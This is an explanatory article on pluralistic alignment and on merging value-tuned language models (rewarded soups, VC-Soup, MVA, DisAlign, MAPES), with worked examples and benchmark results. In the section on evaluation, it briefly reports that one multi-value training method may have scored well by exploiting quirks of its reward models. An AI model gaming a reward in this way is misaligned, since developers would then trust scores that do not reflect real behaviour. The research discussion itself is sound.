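# Which form of pluralism merged value models can deliver

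## Three kinds of pluralism, and what merging value-tuned models does

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the weights on a very large body of text, then fine-tune them in a shorter round of training that pushes the model towards answers people approve of. Fine-tuning usually assumes one standard of approval, in effect the preferences of an average person. But people disagree about politics, religion, risk and much else, so some researchers make value-tuned models, which are copies of the same model, each fine-tuned for one value (such as honesty) or one group's preferences. Model merging averages each weight across the copies to produce a single model that takes no more computation to run than any one of them.

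Suppose one copy of a model has learned the preferences of city-centre residents, another has learned those of people who drive in every day, and a developer averages the two copies. Whether the resulting model represents both groups depends on what "represent" means, and researchers have used the word in at least three senses.

### What a model would have to do

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set out a roadmap for pluralistic alignment and formally defined the three kinds of pluralism. They write M for a model or system, x for a query and y for a response.

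Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Let R be the set of pairs (x, y) in which y is a reasonable answer to x. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is then

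W(x) = {y ∈ Y | (x, y) ∈ R},

where Y is the set of possible answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic when M(x) = W(x). In words, the model gives the user all the reasonable answers and leaves out the unreasonable ones. A single response can qualify if it draws the whole set together.

In steerable pluralism, a model M takes an attribute as input along with the query. Let A be a set of attributes that the model might reflect, such as a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a community. The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for a query x and an attribute a from A, the response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, meaning that it is consistent with a or follows from it.

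A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population G if it is as likely to give response y to prompt x as G is.

The differences are easier to see with a contested local question from Wu and Bodhwani's *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026): should the city expand car-free streets? Suppose, using invented percentages, that 50% of residents would expand them broadly (answer A), 30% would expand them with exemptions (B) and 20% would keep current access (C). An Overton-pluralistic model sets out A, B and C in its reply. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility explains that priority and follows it. A distributionally pluralistic model asked the question a thousand times answers A about 500 times, B about 300 and C about 200.

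These behaviours conflict. A reply that lays out A, B and C is a poor imitation of a survey respondent, since respondents pick one. A model that matches the survey gives a user who asks only once a single opinion, which is C one time in five. If the user asks often enough, the collected answers cover the window, which is why Sorensen and colleagues suggest drawing several samples as one way to simulate Overton pluralism. But a model can also cover the window and get the shares wrong, for example by answering A, B and C a third of the time each. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a single model may be unable to satisfy every definition, and that Overton and distributional pluralism in particular may be at odds.

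Each definition also requires someone to make a decision. For the Overton window, someone must judge which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance. Steering requires a list of permitted attributes, and broad ones ("rural", "Catholic") encourage stereotypes. Distributional pluralism requires a named population whose answers are known, but nobody has collected those answers for most open-ended questions. It also matches the population's proportions, so the model will often express a harmful opinion if many people hold it.

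### How merging works

The procedure starts from one base model with weights θ₀. The developer makes several copies and tunes each separately, on its own data or towards its own reward, so that copy i ends up with weights θᵢ. Subtracting the base from the copy leaves a difference vector,

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀,

a list, as long as the model itself, of how far tuning moved each weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced these under the name of task vectors. The developer then picks a coefficient λᵢ for each copy, multiplies each difference vector by its coefficient and adds the results to the base. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) states the general formula:

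θ(merge) = θ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢτᵢ.

If the coefficients sum to one, the base cancels and the merge is the weighted average Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ. If they sum to less than one, some of the base remains, and if they sum to more, the merge overshoots. Setting one copy's coefficient to one and the rest to zero returns that copy unchanged.

A single weight might be 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 after tuning for city-centre residents and 0.44 after tuning for drivers. Merging with coefficients of one half adds half of each change (+0.10 and −0.06) to the base weight, giving 0.52. Because the changes have opposite signs, the merged weight loses most of what each tuned copy learned there. Such conflicts are common. *MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computes the direction in which the base model's weights would have to move to improve on each of four values: instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. These directions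 disagreed in sign on about 71% of the weights evaluated.

Merging still works well when the copies have learned different skills. Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of difference vectors from image classifiers and kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialised models. With all eight tasks in one model, they kept 91.2%. Difference vectors can also carry dispositions. They tuned a language model on toxic comments and subtracted its difference vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%. Neither result is much evidence about how merging handles disagreement. Value-tuned models have to give different answers to the same question, which image classifiers for traffic signs and satellite photographs never do.

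Most recent work trains a LoRA adapter, a method Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), instead of tuning all the weights. The base model stays frozen. For a weight matrix W₀, the developer trains two thin matrices B and A whose product has the same shape as W₀, and the adapted layer uses W₀ + BA. Up to a scaling constant, BA is the difference vector for that layer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the storage for each adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions then need about 354 GB, including the base model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 TB. An operator can add BA to the base weights without slowing the model, and later subtract it and add another adapter. Keeping many value-tuned models therefore takes little storage, so merging them into one needs a justification other than saving disk space.

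Song and Zheng (2026) explain in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that the hidden units inside a neural network can be reordered without changing what it computes. Two networks that start from different random weights will therefore store similar features in different places, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated features. Copies lightly tuned from one base keep its arrangement, and their weights stay close together. Song and Zheng show that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the error of an equal average of two copies exceeds their mean error by at most an amount proportional to the square of the distance between their weights.

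Researchers call the favourable case linear mode connectivity. In the version that Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, use for models tuned to different rewards, it holds when, for every reward Rₖ and every choice of coefficients that are non-negative and sum to one,

Rₖ(Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ λᵢRₖ(θᵢ).

The left side is the merged model's score, and the right side is the average of the separate models' scores, using the same weights as the merge. Song and Zheng state a looser condition, that the error along the straight line between two models never rises much above the worse model's error. Rame and colleagues treat their inequality as a working hypothesis. It held in their experiments, and they proved that it holds approximately in a simplified setting where the models' weights remain close.

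### One merge, a family of merges, or a system that holds several

Papers on merging build three different kinds of thing, and a claim about pluralism can be true of one and false of another.

A fixed merge is one set of weights, with coefficients chosen in advance, that everyone uses. *VC-Soup* (2026) produces one by training a difference vector for each value on examples that score consistently across the values, combining the vectors linearly, and selecting one final model from the candidates. Kim and Lee also end with a single model. They train an adapter for each of their four values and merge the adapters with a separate weighting at each position in the network, so no single λ describes an adapter's influence. A final round of training repairs some of the damage from merging.

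A family of merges is the set of models that can be made from the same value-tuned models by changing the merging coefficients, λ. In rewarded soups, the standard example, the developer trains one model per reward and then chooses λ to suit a given user, with no further training. The aim is to trace a Pareto front, the set of models that nobody can improve on one reward without losing on another.

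A system can also store adapters separately and merge different sets of them as needed. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, trained a LoRA adapter for each value of each demographic attribute (one per country, one per age band, and so on) plus a shared adapter that teaches the survey format. To simulate a respondent, they add up the adapters that fit the profile. With two genders, five age bands and fifty countries, to take round numbers, 57 demographic adapters cover 500 profiles, including combinations absent from the training data. Each answer comes from one merged model, but they get the population's distribution by pooling the answers of many simulated respondents across different merges.

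The distinction matters most for steering. Steerable pluralism is defined in terms of M(x, a), so the attribute a has to be supplied somehow. In a family of merged models, it enters through the coefficients: somebody translates the requested perspective into a setting of λ and loads the corresponding weights. In the system that Cao and colleagues built, it enters through the choice of adapters, and the prompt contains only the survey question and its answer options. Sorensen and colleagues wrote their definitions for "a model or system", so a selection mechanism and the models it selects from can together count as M. They also list model soups, their name for merges of this type, among the promising ways to steer a model between objectives.

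A fixed merge has the same weights for every user, so users can steer it towards a perspective only through the prompt. That is possible in principle. Kim and Lee, for instance, trained each adapter with the name of the value and a target score in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), although their final training stage puts the merged model under one unified value condition. But an ordinary unmerged model also reacts when a prompt names a perspective. Before crediting a merge with steerability, one would want to give the same prompts to the base model and see whether the merge follows them more faithfully. Wu and Bodhwani caution that, for either model, a change in the output shows only that the model responded to the label, which may mean it produced a stereotype. For a group whose answers are on record, they propose measuring how far conditioning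 moves the model's answers towards those of the actual people.

### Combining answers and measuring a match

Merging models combines their weights, but their answers may not combine in a corresponding way. "Corresponding" has two natural interpretations.

The mixture is the weighted arithmetic average of the separate answer distributions, P(y) = Σᵢ λᵢPᵢ(y).

The geometric pool is their weighted geometric average, rescaled to sum to one, P(y) ∝ Πᵢ Pᵢ(y)^λᵢ.

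A language model gives each possible token or answer a raw score, its logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Averaging the logits of several models therefore gives exactly the geometric pool. Kim and Lee use such an average as the target in their final training stage.

When a population is made up of groups that do not overlap and together include everybody, Wu and Bodhwani write its distribution as a mixture, the sum of the group distributions, each weighted by the group's share. Cao and colleagues add logits, which multiplies probabilities. Their adapters describe attributes of one person, who might be a woman, under thirty and Brazilian, and multiplying is correct if those attributes are independent given the question and the answer. City residents and commuting drivers are different people, so a model of both groups has to add their probabilities.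 Setting the merge coefficients to the groups' population shares does not automatically produce this sum, because the coefficients multiply the models' weights rather than their probabilities.

Two measures of distance recur in this literature. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions P and Q, TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, and it equals the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one into the other. Jensen-Shannon distance compares P and Q with their midpoint M = ½(P + Q). One averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/M(y)), and takes the square root. With logarithms to base 2 it runs, like total variation, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. (Some papers report the divergence, before the square root, so figures from different papers may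 not be comparable.)

In the car-free streets example, the population splits 50/30/20. If a model answers A 80% of the time, B 20% and C never, the absolute differences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Total variation is half their sum, 0.30, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.36. The model never gives the answer that a fifth of the city chose, but a reader can't tell that from either number. Wu and Bodhwani give a sharper example, in which a model has a total variation of only 0.1 from a subgroup's answers but never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. They recommend reporting missing answers separately.

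Averages over groups can also hide errors. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's constructed examples, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two probabilities. Its overall distribution is fifty-fifty, which matches the population exactly, but its probability for each group is off by 0.6. A fixed merge that receives no group label can't be checked group by group, because it gives only one distribution for each question.

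Linear mode connectivity does not help here because it is a property of scores. Suppose equal numbers of city-centre residents and drivers rate the three street policies. Residents rate A, B and C at 10, 7 and 0, and drivers rate them at 0, 7 and 10. The model tuned to residents always answers A and the model tuned to drivers always answers C, so each group's average rating of the two models is 5. Suppose also that an equal merge always answers B. Each group rates it 7, which is above the 5 that the inequality requires, and no other policy would please one group more without pleasing the other less. But if each person picked a favourite, half would choose A, half C and nobody B. The total variation distance between the merge and the population is therefore 1, the largest possible. Policy B, expanding car-free streets with exemptions, may well be best for the city, but a merge that always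 recommends it reproduces neither group's answer.

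## The view that merging offers steering to one chosen mixture

A merge that always recommends expanding car-free streets with exemptions represents the city's opinions poorly. It may still suit a user who wants a compromise, and a merge that leans further towards the drivers may suit somebody else. Some researchers therefore treat merging as a way to offer all of these models and let each user choose one. The "mixture" that the user chooses is a blend of values set through the coefficients, not the mixture of answer distributions defined earlier.

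### A set of models instead of one

This view comes from Rewarded soups, in which Rame and colleagues argue that no single model can suit everyone. A developer who tunes one model has to settle the trade-offs between values before training begins, usually by aiming at a consensus user. Engineers then make choices that belong to the people affected, and users can't easily see what they chose. Rame and colleagues borrow the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" for models that reflect a small number of raters, most of them in the United States. They conclude that developers should aim for a set of models that covers the possible trade-offs, so that the choice comes after training.

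The established way to build such a set is to retrain for each trade-off. A reward model is a network that scores text roughly as a group of human raters would, and reinforcement learning adjusts a language model's weights to raise that score. For a user who cares 70% about reward R₁ and 30% about R₂, the developer trains a model on 0.7R₁ + 0.3R₂. Each different trade-off needs another training run. If preferences come in steps of 10%, two rewards require 11 runs, four require 286 and five require 1,001. Larger steps would be risky because a small change in preferences can greatly change the best solution.

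In rewarded soups, the developer trains a separate model for each reward, all from the same starting weights. The developer then merges the models using many randomly drawn sets of non-negative coefficients that sum to one, scores the merges on validation examples using the reward the user cares about, and gives the user the highest-scoring merge. If the user's priorities change, the developer can pick new coefficients without further training.

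### What the hypotheses promise

Two working hypotheses support the recipe. The first, linear mode connectivity, is fairly weak because it requires only that a merge match the average of the value-tuned models' scores, and retraining might do much better. The second is that the merges cover the Pareto front. This means that for every trade-off the same training procedure could reach where no score can be raised without lowering another, some choice of coefficients gives a model with the same scores.

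Lemma 1 draws the consequence for a user. Suppose that her reward is a weighted sum of the trained rewards,

R̂ = Σᵢ μ̂ᵢRᵢ,

where the weights μ̂ᵢ express her priorities and sum to one. If the second hypothesis holds, some merge maximizes R̂. The proof is short. Take the weights θ that maximize R̂, and assume that she gives every reward some importance. If θ were off the Pareto front, another model would do at least as well on every reward and better on one, so it would have a higher R̂, which is a contradiction. So θ is on the front, and by the second hypothesis some merge matches its scores on every reward, and therefore on R̂ too.

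The lemma does not imply that the coefficients λ should equal the priorities μ̂. Rame and colleagues analyze a simple case in which each reward i falls from its peak in proportion to the square of the distance in weight space, with steepness ηᵢ. The best coefficients are then proportional to μ̂ᵢηᵢ. If a user cares equally about two rewards, one three times as steep as the other, the best coefficients are 0.75 for the steeper reward and 0.25 for the other. The difference may matter little in practice. In their image-captioning experiments, setting λ equal to μ̂ came close to the best merge, and so did choosing λ on validation data.

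They also bound what merging can lose when the steepness differs from weight to weight, because a single coefficient per model can't then be right for every weight. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness at any weight, and let Δ be the reward that a value-tuned model loses when someone swaps it for the other one (the same for both). For a user with equal priorities, the bound works out to

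(M − 1)² / 4(M + 1)²

of Δ. At M = 2 the best merge falls short of the true optimum by less than 3% of Δ, and at M = 10 by up to 17%. Rewards that pull a model in very different directions tend to have a large M.

Lemma 1 also covers only users whose priorities the trained rewards measure. If the rewards score completeness and accuracy, no setting of the coefficients is guaranteed to serve a user who mostly wants religious sensitivity. Rame and colleagues suggest training on more and more rewards so that their combinations cover more of what people want.

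### How the merges compared with retraining

Their main language experiments use LLaMA-7B, which they first tuned to follow instructions. For news summaries, they trained one LoRA adapter on a reward for completeness and another on a reward for factual faithfulness to the article. They then varied the coefficient from 0 to 1 and compared the resulting curve with one from retraining for many trade-offs. They did the same for summaries of Reddit posts.

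Rame and colleagues summarize each curve with one number, the hypervolume. They compute it as the area above the front, up to an ideal point, so smaller is better, whereas many papers use the area under the front, where bigger is better. On news, the merges scored 0.367 and retraining scored 0.340, which is about 7% better. On Reddit posts, the merges scored 1.176, under 1% better than retraining at 1.186. Merging two training runs therefore came close to what many runs achieved, and this is the best evidence for the view.

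Summaries of a news story about vigilante mobs in Malawi killing suspected vampires show what the coefficient does. The model tuned for completeness mentioned the killings, the UN, the US embassy and the no-go zones they had declared. The model tuned for faithfulness wrote only that "vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." As the weight on faithfulness increased, the merged models' summaries gradually lost detail but stayed grammatical. With 20% to 40% of the weight on faithfulness, they also gave a death toll of nine, which neither original model mentioned, so a merge isn't limited to wording the original models would produce.

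But the rewards in these experiments are a poor proxy for human disagreement. Outside summarization, the reward models all judge whether an answer is adequate, and they differ in their architecture and training procedure. For a general assistant, Rame and colleagues average four models, each tuned on one of these reward models, which gives little evidence of how averaging would work for four communities with different convictions.

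Merging did worse when the rewards conflicted. With two aesthetic rewards for generated images, merging beat retraining, and a merge with 10% or 20% of its weight on the second model beat the first model even on the first model's own reward. Rame and colleagues then added a third reward, for images that a detector classes as safe. This reward favoured low-quality images, because the detector flags them less often, and with all three rewards retraining won. Retraining also won in captioning when one of the two rewards was METEOR, and tuning on METEOR lowered the other scores. Adding a retrained halfway model to the captioning merge improved the front, so the original merges had not covered all of it. Rame and colleagues conclude that merging gains most over retraining when the rewards are similar, and they accept that it will probably do less well when the rewards are fully opposed. This is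 awkward for pluralism, since people most need a choice of models when their values differ sharply.

### A trade-off is different from a perspective

Sorensen and colleagues describe a kind of test that fits rewarded soups closely, the trade-off steerable benchmark. It starts with a list of objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a set F of functions that each combine the objectives into one score. Write M_f for the model steered to function f. The model is steerable to F if, for every f and f′ in F,

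f(M_f) ≥ f(M_f′),

so that no other setting serves f better than its own. In rewarded soups, f is the user's weighting and M_f is the merge chosen for it.

For example, let f₁ give helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, and let f₂ reverse them. One merge scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and another scores 5 and 8. The first merge gets 8.0 under f₁ and 5.0 under f₂, while the second gets 5.6 and 7.4. Each user does better with a different merge, so the family passes.

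But a fixed model that scores 9 and 8 also passes, because it is the same model under every setting, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. Sorensen and colleagues suggest adding up each f(M_f) to get an overall benchmark score. The fixed model gets 17.0 and the steerable family gets 15.4. That ranking is sensible if everyone wants more of both values, but wrong if users want different answers, as city-centre residents and drivers do. The benchmark also assumes that people can trade one value against another on a common scale, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values deny this.

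Steerable pluralism requires a model to faithfully reflect a requested perspective. If that perspective is a single value, such as honesty, a reward model for honesty is a reasonable measure of faithfulness. Sorensen and colleagues list reward models as one such measure, along with human annotators. A family of merges with an honesty coefficient can therefore count as steerable with respect to honesty. The case is weaker when the perspective belongs to a group, because its members disagree and training a model to maximize their average approval does not reward preserving that disagreement.

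Suppose that, among shopkeepers on the streets the city may close to cars, 10% would expand the car-free area broadly (A), 30% would expand it with exemptions (B) and 60% would keep current access (C). On average, they rate the three answers 2, 5 and 8. A developer tunes a model on their ratings and merges it with the base model, with λ as the tuned model's coefficient. All the numbers are invented.

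| Source of the answers | A | B | C | Shopkeepers' average rating | Total variation from the shopkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (λ = 0) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| Merge with λ = 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 35% | 5.3 | 0.25 |
| Tuned model (λ = 1) | 0% | 10% | 90% | 7.7 | 0.30 |
| The shopkeepers | 10% | 30% | 60% | 6.5 | 0 |

The rating keeps rising as λ goes up, and the tuned model outscores the shopkeepers' own answers. But the merge at λ = 0.5 is closer to what shopkeepers think. A developer who follows the recipe and selects λ by reward would choose λ = 1 and get a model that caricatures shopkeepers by never supporting broad expansion.

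Rame and colleagues worry instead that models fitted to each user may reinforce biases and narrow what people read. They favour personalization within limits and suggest that carefully inspected value-tuned models could set those limits. Somebody would still have to choose which perspectives the coefficients can reach.

### Smoother merging with less disagreement

Later work tries to fix the conflicts between value-tuned models. *VC-Soup* puts the fix in the training data. The data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a response that a rater preferred and one that the rater rejected. The researchers score both responses with a reward model for each value, and put the scores on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The gap for a value is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The consistency score for n values is then

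VC = (sum of the gaps) / (√n × √(sum of the squared gaps)),

which is the cosine of the angle between the list of gaps and a list of ones. It equals 1 if all the values favour the preferred response equally, and it is negative if the gaps add up to less than zero.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. The rater preferred detailed instructions to a suggestion to call a professional. On the common scale, the instructions score 1.0 higher for helpfulness and 0.4 lower for harmlessness. The consistency score is

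(1.0 − 0.4) / (√2 × √(1.0² + 0.4²)) = 0.6 / 1.52 ≈ 0.39.

A threshold of 0.7, which the researchers use when they test the parts of their method, removes this pair from the training set. If the instructions had been safer by 0.5, the score would be 0.95 and the pair would stay. With two values and a threshold of 0.7, a pair stays only if the same response scores higher on both values, or if the gap against it on one value is at most about a hundredth of the gap in its favour on the other. The wasp pair would stay at a threshold of 0, which requires only that the gaps add up to at least zero.

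The researchers then train one model per value on the surviving pairs, merge the models with a range of coefficients and keep the merges on the Pareto front. They can select a single final model from this family. They use LLaMA2-7B and about 160,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. To test the filter, they run the same steps with and without it. Higher scores are better.

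| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.269 | −0.518 |
| Tuned for helpfulness, all pairs | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| Tuned for harmlessness, all pairs | −1.619 | 1.115 |
| Merge of these two | 1.624 | −0.010 |
| Tuned for helpfulness, consistent pairs | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| Tuned for harmlessness, consistent pairs | 1.248 | 0.710 |
| Merge of these two | 2.199 | 0.568 |

The filtered merge beats the unfiltered one on both values. In a test that added honesty, the filtered merge scored 2.617 for helpfulness, 0.106 for harmlessness and 4.439 for honesty, while ordinary merging scored 1.277, −1.381 and 0.678. GPT-4 also judged the filtered merge's responses better than those of every rival method.

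But the filter shrinks the range of models a user can choose from. Before filtering, the two value-tuned models are 3.99 points apart on helpfulness and 3.67 on harmlessness. After filtering, they are 0.85 and 0.59 apart, about 21% and 16% of the original distances. The researchers' plots also show that the fronts improve but get shorter as the threshold rises, and they acknowledge that this may reduce diversity.

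The exchange is probably worth it for two values that everybody holds, because few people want a model that is harmless and useless, and the filter removes that option. But it could defeat the purpose when the preferences come from two opposed groups. If residents prefer "expand the car-free area" to "keep current access" exactly as strongly as drivers prefer the reverse, the pair scores 0 and a threshold of 0.7 removes it. The remaining pairs are ones where residents and drivers agree, perhaps because one response is clearer or gives the correct bus times. Two models trained on those pairs will merge very smoothly, but changing the coefficient between them will have little effect on the merged model's position on car access.

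Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, kept all the data and changed the training. Their method, MVA, trains the value-tuned models one after another. From the second model on, it penalizes statistical dependence between the new difference vector and the earlier ones, measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear dependence. MVA then lets each coefficient take any value between 0 and 1 instead of requiring the coefficients to sum to one, so a merge can include two difference vectors at full strength.

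On the Anthropic data, merging without either change scored −0.140 for helpfulness and 0.098 for harmlessness. Freeing the coefficients alone raised these to 0.663 and 0.331, the penalty alone to 1.560 and 0.519, and both together to 1.660 and 0.606. The penalty therefore accounted for most of the improvement. MVA did less well in *VC-Soup*'s later three-value test. It beat ordinary merging on helpfulness and harmlessness but scored only 0.159 on honesty, compared with 0.678 for ordinary merging.

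MVA and *VC-Soup* change the difference vectors in opposite ways. MVA brings their cosine similarity closer to zero, so that they point in unrelated directions, while *VC-Soup* filters the data to make them more similar. Either change can prevent two models from cancelling each other out. However, changing the coefficients has little effect if the vectors are nearly the same, whereas each coefficient may control its own value if the vectors are independent, provided that independence between weights carries over to behaviour.

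### Turning up one value can shift others

That condition is demanding. *Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that data on human values mix several correlated values. Models tuned on such data end up similar, so changing one model's contribution may unintentionally affect other values.

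A simplified example shows why. Suppose that tuning for honesty moves a model 3 units in a direction common to all the values, such as general agreeableness, and 1 unit in a direction specific to honesty. Tuning for fairness also moves it 3 units in the common direction, and 1 unit in its own. Raising the honesty coefficient by 0.5 then moves the model 1.5 units in the common direction and only 0.5 in the honesty direction, so most of the change is one the user didn't ask for. The researchers' method, DisAlign, first extracts what the value-tuned models have in common, then splits the rest into components for each value that a developer can adjust separately. They report more accurate control of values than existing methods on three data sets based on different value frameworks.

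Merging isn't the only technique that shifts values it wasn't meant to change. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines steering that changes a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights alone. The model was scored on the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Steering towards achievement raised achievement, but also noticeably raised power, stimulation and other values, which the paper calls value leakage. A merge developer therefore can't assume that replacing coefficients with another form of control would remove the unintended shifts.

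It is also unclear how much of this leakage is an error. Achievement and power are adjacent in Schwartz's theory, and people who care a lot about one tend to care about the other. A model that raised achievement without changing power might therefore be less like a real ambitious person. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models*, criticize existing methods for treating values as independent and equally important. Shifts in other values are errors if the aim is to steer only one value, but if the aim is to represent a group, those values should shift as much as they do among its members.

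Most merging experiments can't separate these cases because their coefficients sum to one. *VC-Soup* reports that helpfulness rose and harmlessness fell as the helpfulness coefficient increased, and takes this as a sign of effective control. But the harmlessness coefficient fell at the same time, so the result doesn't show whether the helpfulness vector itself reduces harmlessness. MVA's coefficients are independent, so a developer can isolate one vector's effect by raising its coefficient and holding the others fixed.

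### What would show that a coefficient steers faithfully to a group

Rame and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and *VC-Soup* all measure success mainly with automatic scores, and the last two also use GPT-4 as a judge. None of them compares a merged model with the recorded answers of a group. The automatic judges don't always agree with each other. *VC-Soup* reports that a method which trains on several values at once could get competitive reward scores and still lose to *VC-Soup* when GPT-4 was the judge, possibly because the method had learned to exploit quirks of the reward models.

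A better test would start with the group-tuned model, before any merging. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) combines models of different communities and assumes that each one represents its community well, an assumption it calls strong and difficult to test. Developers can test it, at least for survey questions, by keeping some questions out of the training data, ideally on topics that the training never touched, and comparing the model's answers on them with the group's. If the tuned model fails on these questions, a good score for the merged model on familiar ones would show little about the group's outlook.

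The developer could then keep the rewarded-soups recipe and change only how she selects the coefficient. She would choose the one that brings the merged model's answers closest to the group's on half of the held-out questions, rather than the one with the highest reward, and report the distance on the other half. In the shopkeeper example, this would select 0.5 over 1. The comparison also needs the prompted base model as a baseline and some questions that the group answers like everyone else. If merging also shifts the answers to those questions, the model has probably learned a stereotype.

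Intermediate settings need their own check. *VALUEFLOW*, another 2026 ICML paper, criticizes existing evaluations for detecting whether a value is present in a model's answers without measuring its strength on a calibrated scale. Without such a scale, a coefficient of 0.5 has no fixed meaning, and Rame and colleagues' analysis shows that the right coefficient can be 0.75 for a user who wants an even balance. A developer could calibrate the coefficient against people. Suppose the developer has one model tuned on a strongly religious country and one tuned on a strongly secular country, and surveys place a third country about halfway between them. If some merge of the two models matches the third country's answers on questions not used to choose the coefficient, the intermediate settings describe actual people. If none does, a user who picks the middle gets a model with middling scores whose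 opinions may not match anyone's.

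## The view that one fixed merge can serve several values at once

Letting users choose the merging coefficients is useful only if they want different things from a model. Nearly everybody wants answers that are honest, helpful and to the point, and a user who already gets all of that has no reason to adjust the coefficients. A developer might therefore merge the value-tuned models once, keep the best result and serve it to everyone.

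Kim and Lee make the strongest case that one fixed merge can serve several values. If a developer tunes one model on several values together, training for each value changes the same weights, and progress on one can undo progress on another. Kim and Lee prevent this during training by using a separate adapter for each value, then handle conflicts between the values when they merge the adapters. Users have no settings to choose, and the merged model takes no extra computing to run. Training with the whole method, MAPES, takes 15–19% more computing time than tuning one model in the standard way.

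### How MAPES makes one model from four

The training data come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs in which every response has scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. For each pair, Kim and Lee subtract the rejected response's scores from the preferred response's and assign the pair to the value with the largest gap. They drop pairs with no positive gap and reduce every value's set to the size of the smallest, which leaves 5,457 pairs per value.

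They then train one LoRA adapter per value by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Pairs that single out one value count for more. With their settings, the weight of a pair is

w = (g / average g) × (1 + max(e, 0)),

where g is the gap on the pair's own value and e is the amount by which g exceeds the mean gap on the other three. Suppose the average g is 2. A pair with a gap of 3 on honesty and 0 on everything else gets a weight of 1.5 × 4 = 6, while a pair with a gap of 3 on all four values gets 1.5. The filter in *VC-Soup* has nearly the opposite effect. At a threshold of 0.7 it would remove the honesty-only pair, whose consistency score is 0.5, and keep the pair on which all four values agree.

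In each adapter, Kim and Lee keep only the largest fifth of the weight changes and set the rest to zero. At each weight, they add up the surviving changes and discard any whose sign differs from that of the sum. They then average the remaining changes, counting a change up to twice as much if it goes in the direction that would strengthen the base model's preference for the adapter's value. They estimate that direction from 128 pairs per value.

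Suppose honesty tuning changed a weight by +0.08, helpfulness by +0.04, truthfulness by −0.05 and instruction-following by +0.01. The merge drops the instruction-following change because it is too small. The other three sum to +0.07, so the merge also drops the truthfulness change, which is negative. If honesty is weighted 2 and helpfulness 1.5, the merged change is (2 × 0.08 + 1.5 × 0.04) / 3.5 ≈ 0.063. A plain average of the four adapters would give 0.02.

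The final stage trains the merged adapter for one more pass over the data, again using DPO but adding a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the merged model and the average of the four adapters' logits.

### What the merged model scored

Kim and Lee tested the results on five benchmarks and averaged the scores. Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge how often answers to difficult requests beat a reference. IFEval measures whether the model follows explicit instructions. HHH-Alignment and HH-RLHF measure whether the model gives a higher probability to the response people preferred, and TruthfulQA consists of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

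| Model | Average of five benchmarks | Arena-Hard (v0.1) | IFEval | Honesty (HHH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.18 | 29.80 | 39.74 | 49.18 |
| One model, standard DPO | 42.28 | 31.14 | 39.25 | 54.10 |
| Plain average of the four adapters | 46.36 | 31.20 | 34.94 | 67.21 |
| MAPES merge, no final training | 35.70 | 0.30 | 19.96 | 52.46 |
| MAPES merge, final training with DPO only | 46.39 | 24.90 | 34.01 | 68.85 |
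| Full MAPES | 49.02 | 34.20 | 39.93 | 72.13 |

Full MAPES had the highest average on all four base models that Kim and Lee tried, beating the best rival by 1.7 to 3.6 points. It also nearly matched each specialised adapter on that adapter's own value, except for truthfulness. Training the adapters separately seems to help, because a single adapter trained on the same sorted data, followed by the same final stage, averaged only 46.04.

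The plain average did surprisingly well, however. It was the strongest rival to MAPES on both of the larger base models, despite having less training. Kim and Lee gave every other method the equivalent of four passes over the data (for MAPES, three on the adapters and one on the final stage), but the plain average stops after three. They did not report how it would do with a fourth. In the closest comparison, they summed the adapters' difference vectors without their own merge rule and then ran the same final training, which also scored 46.36.

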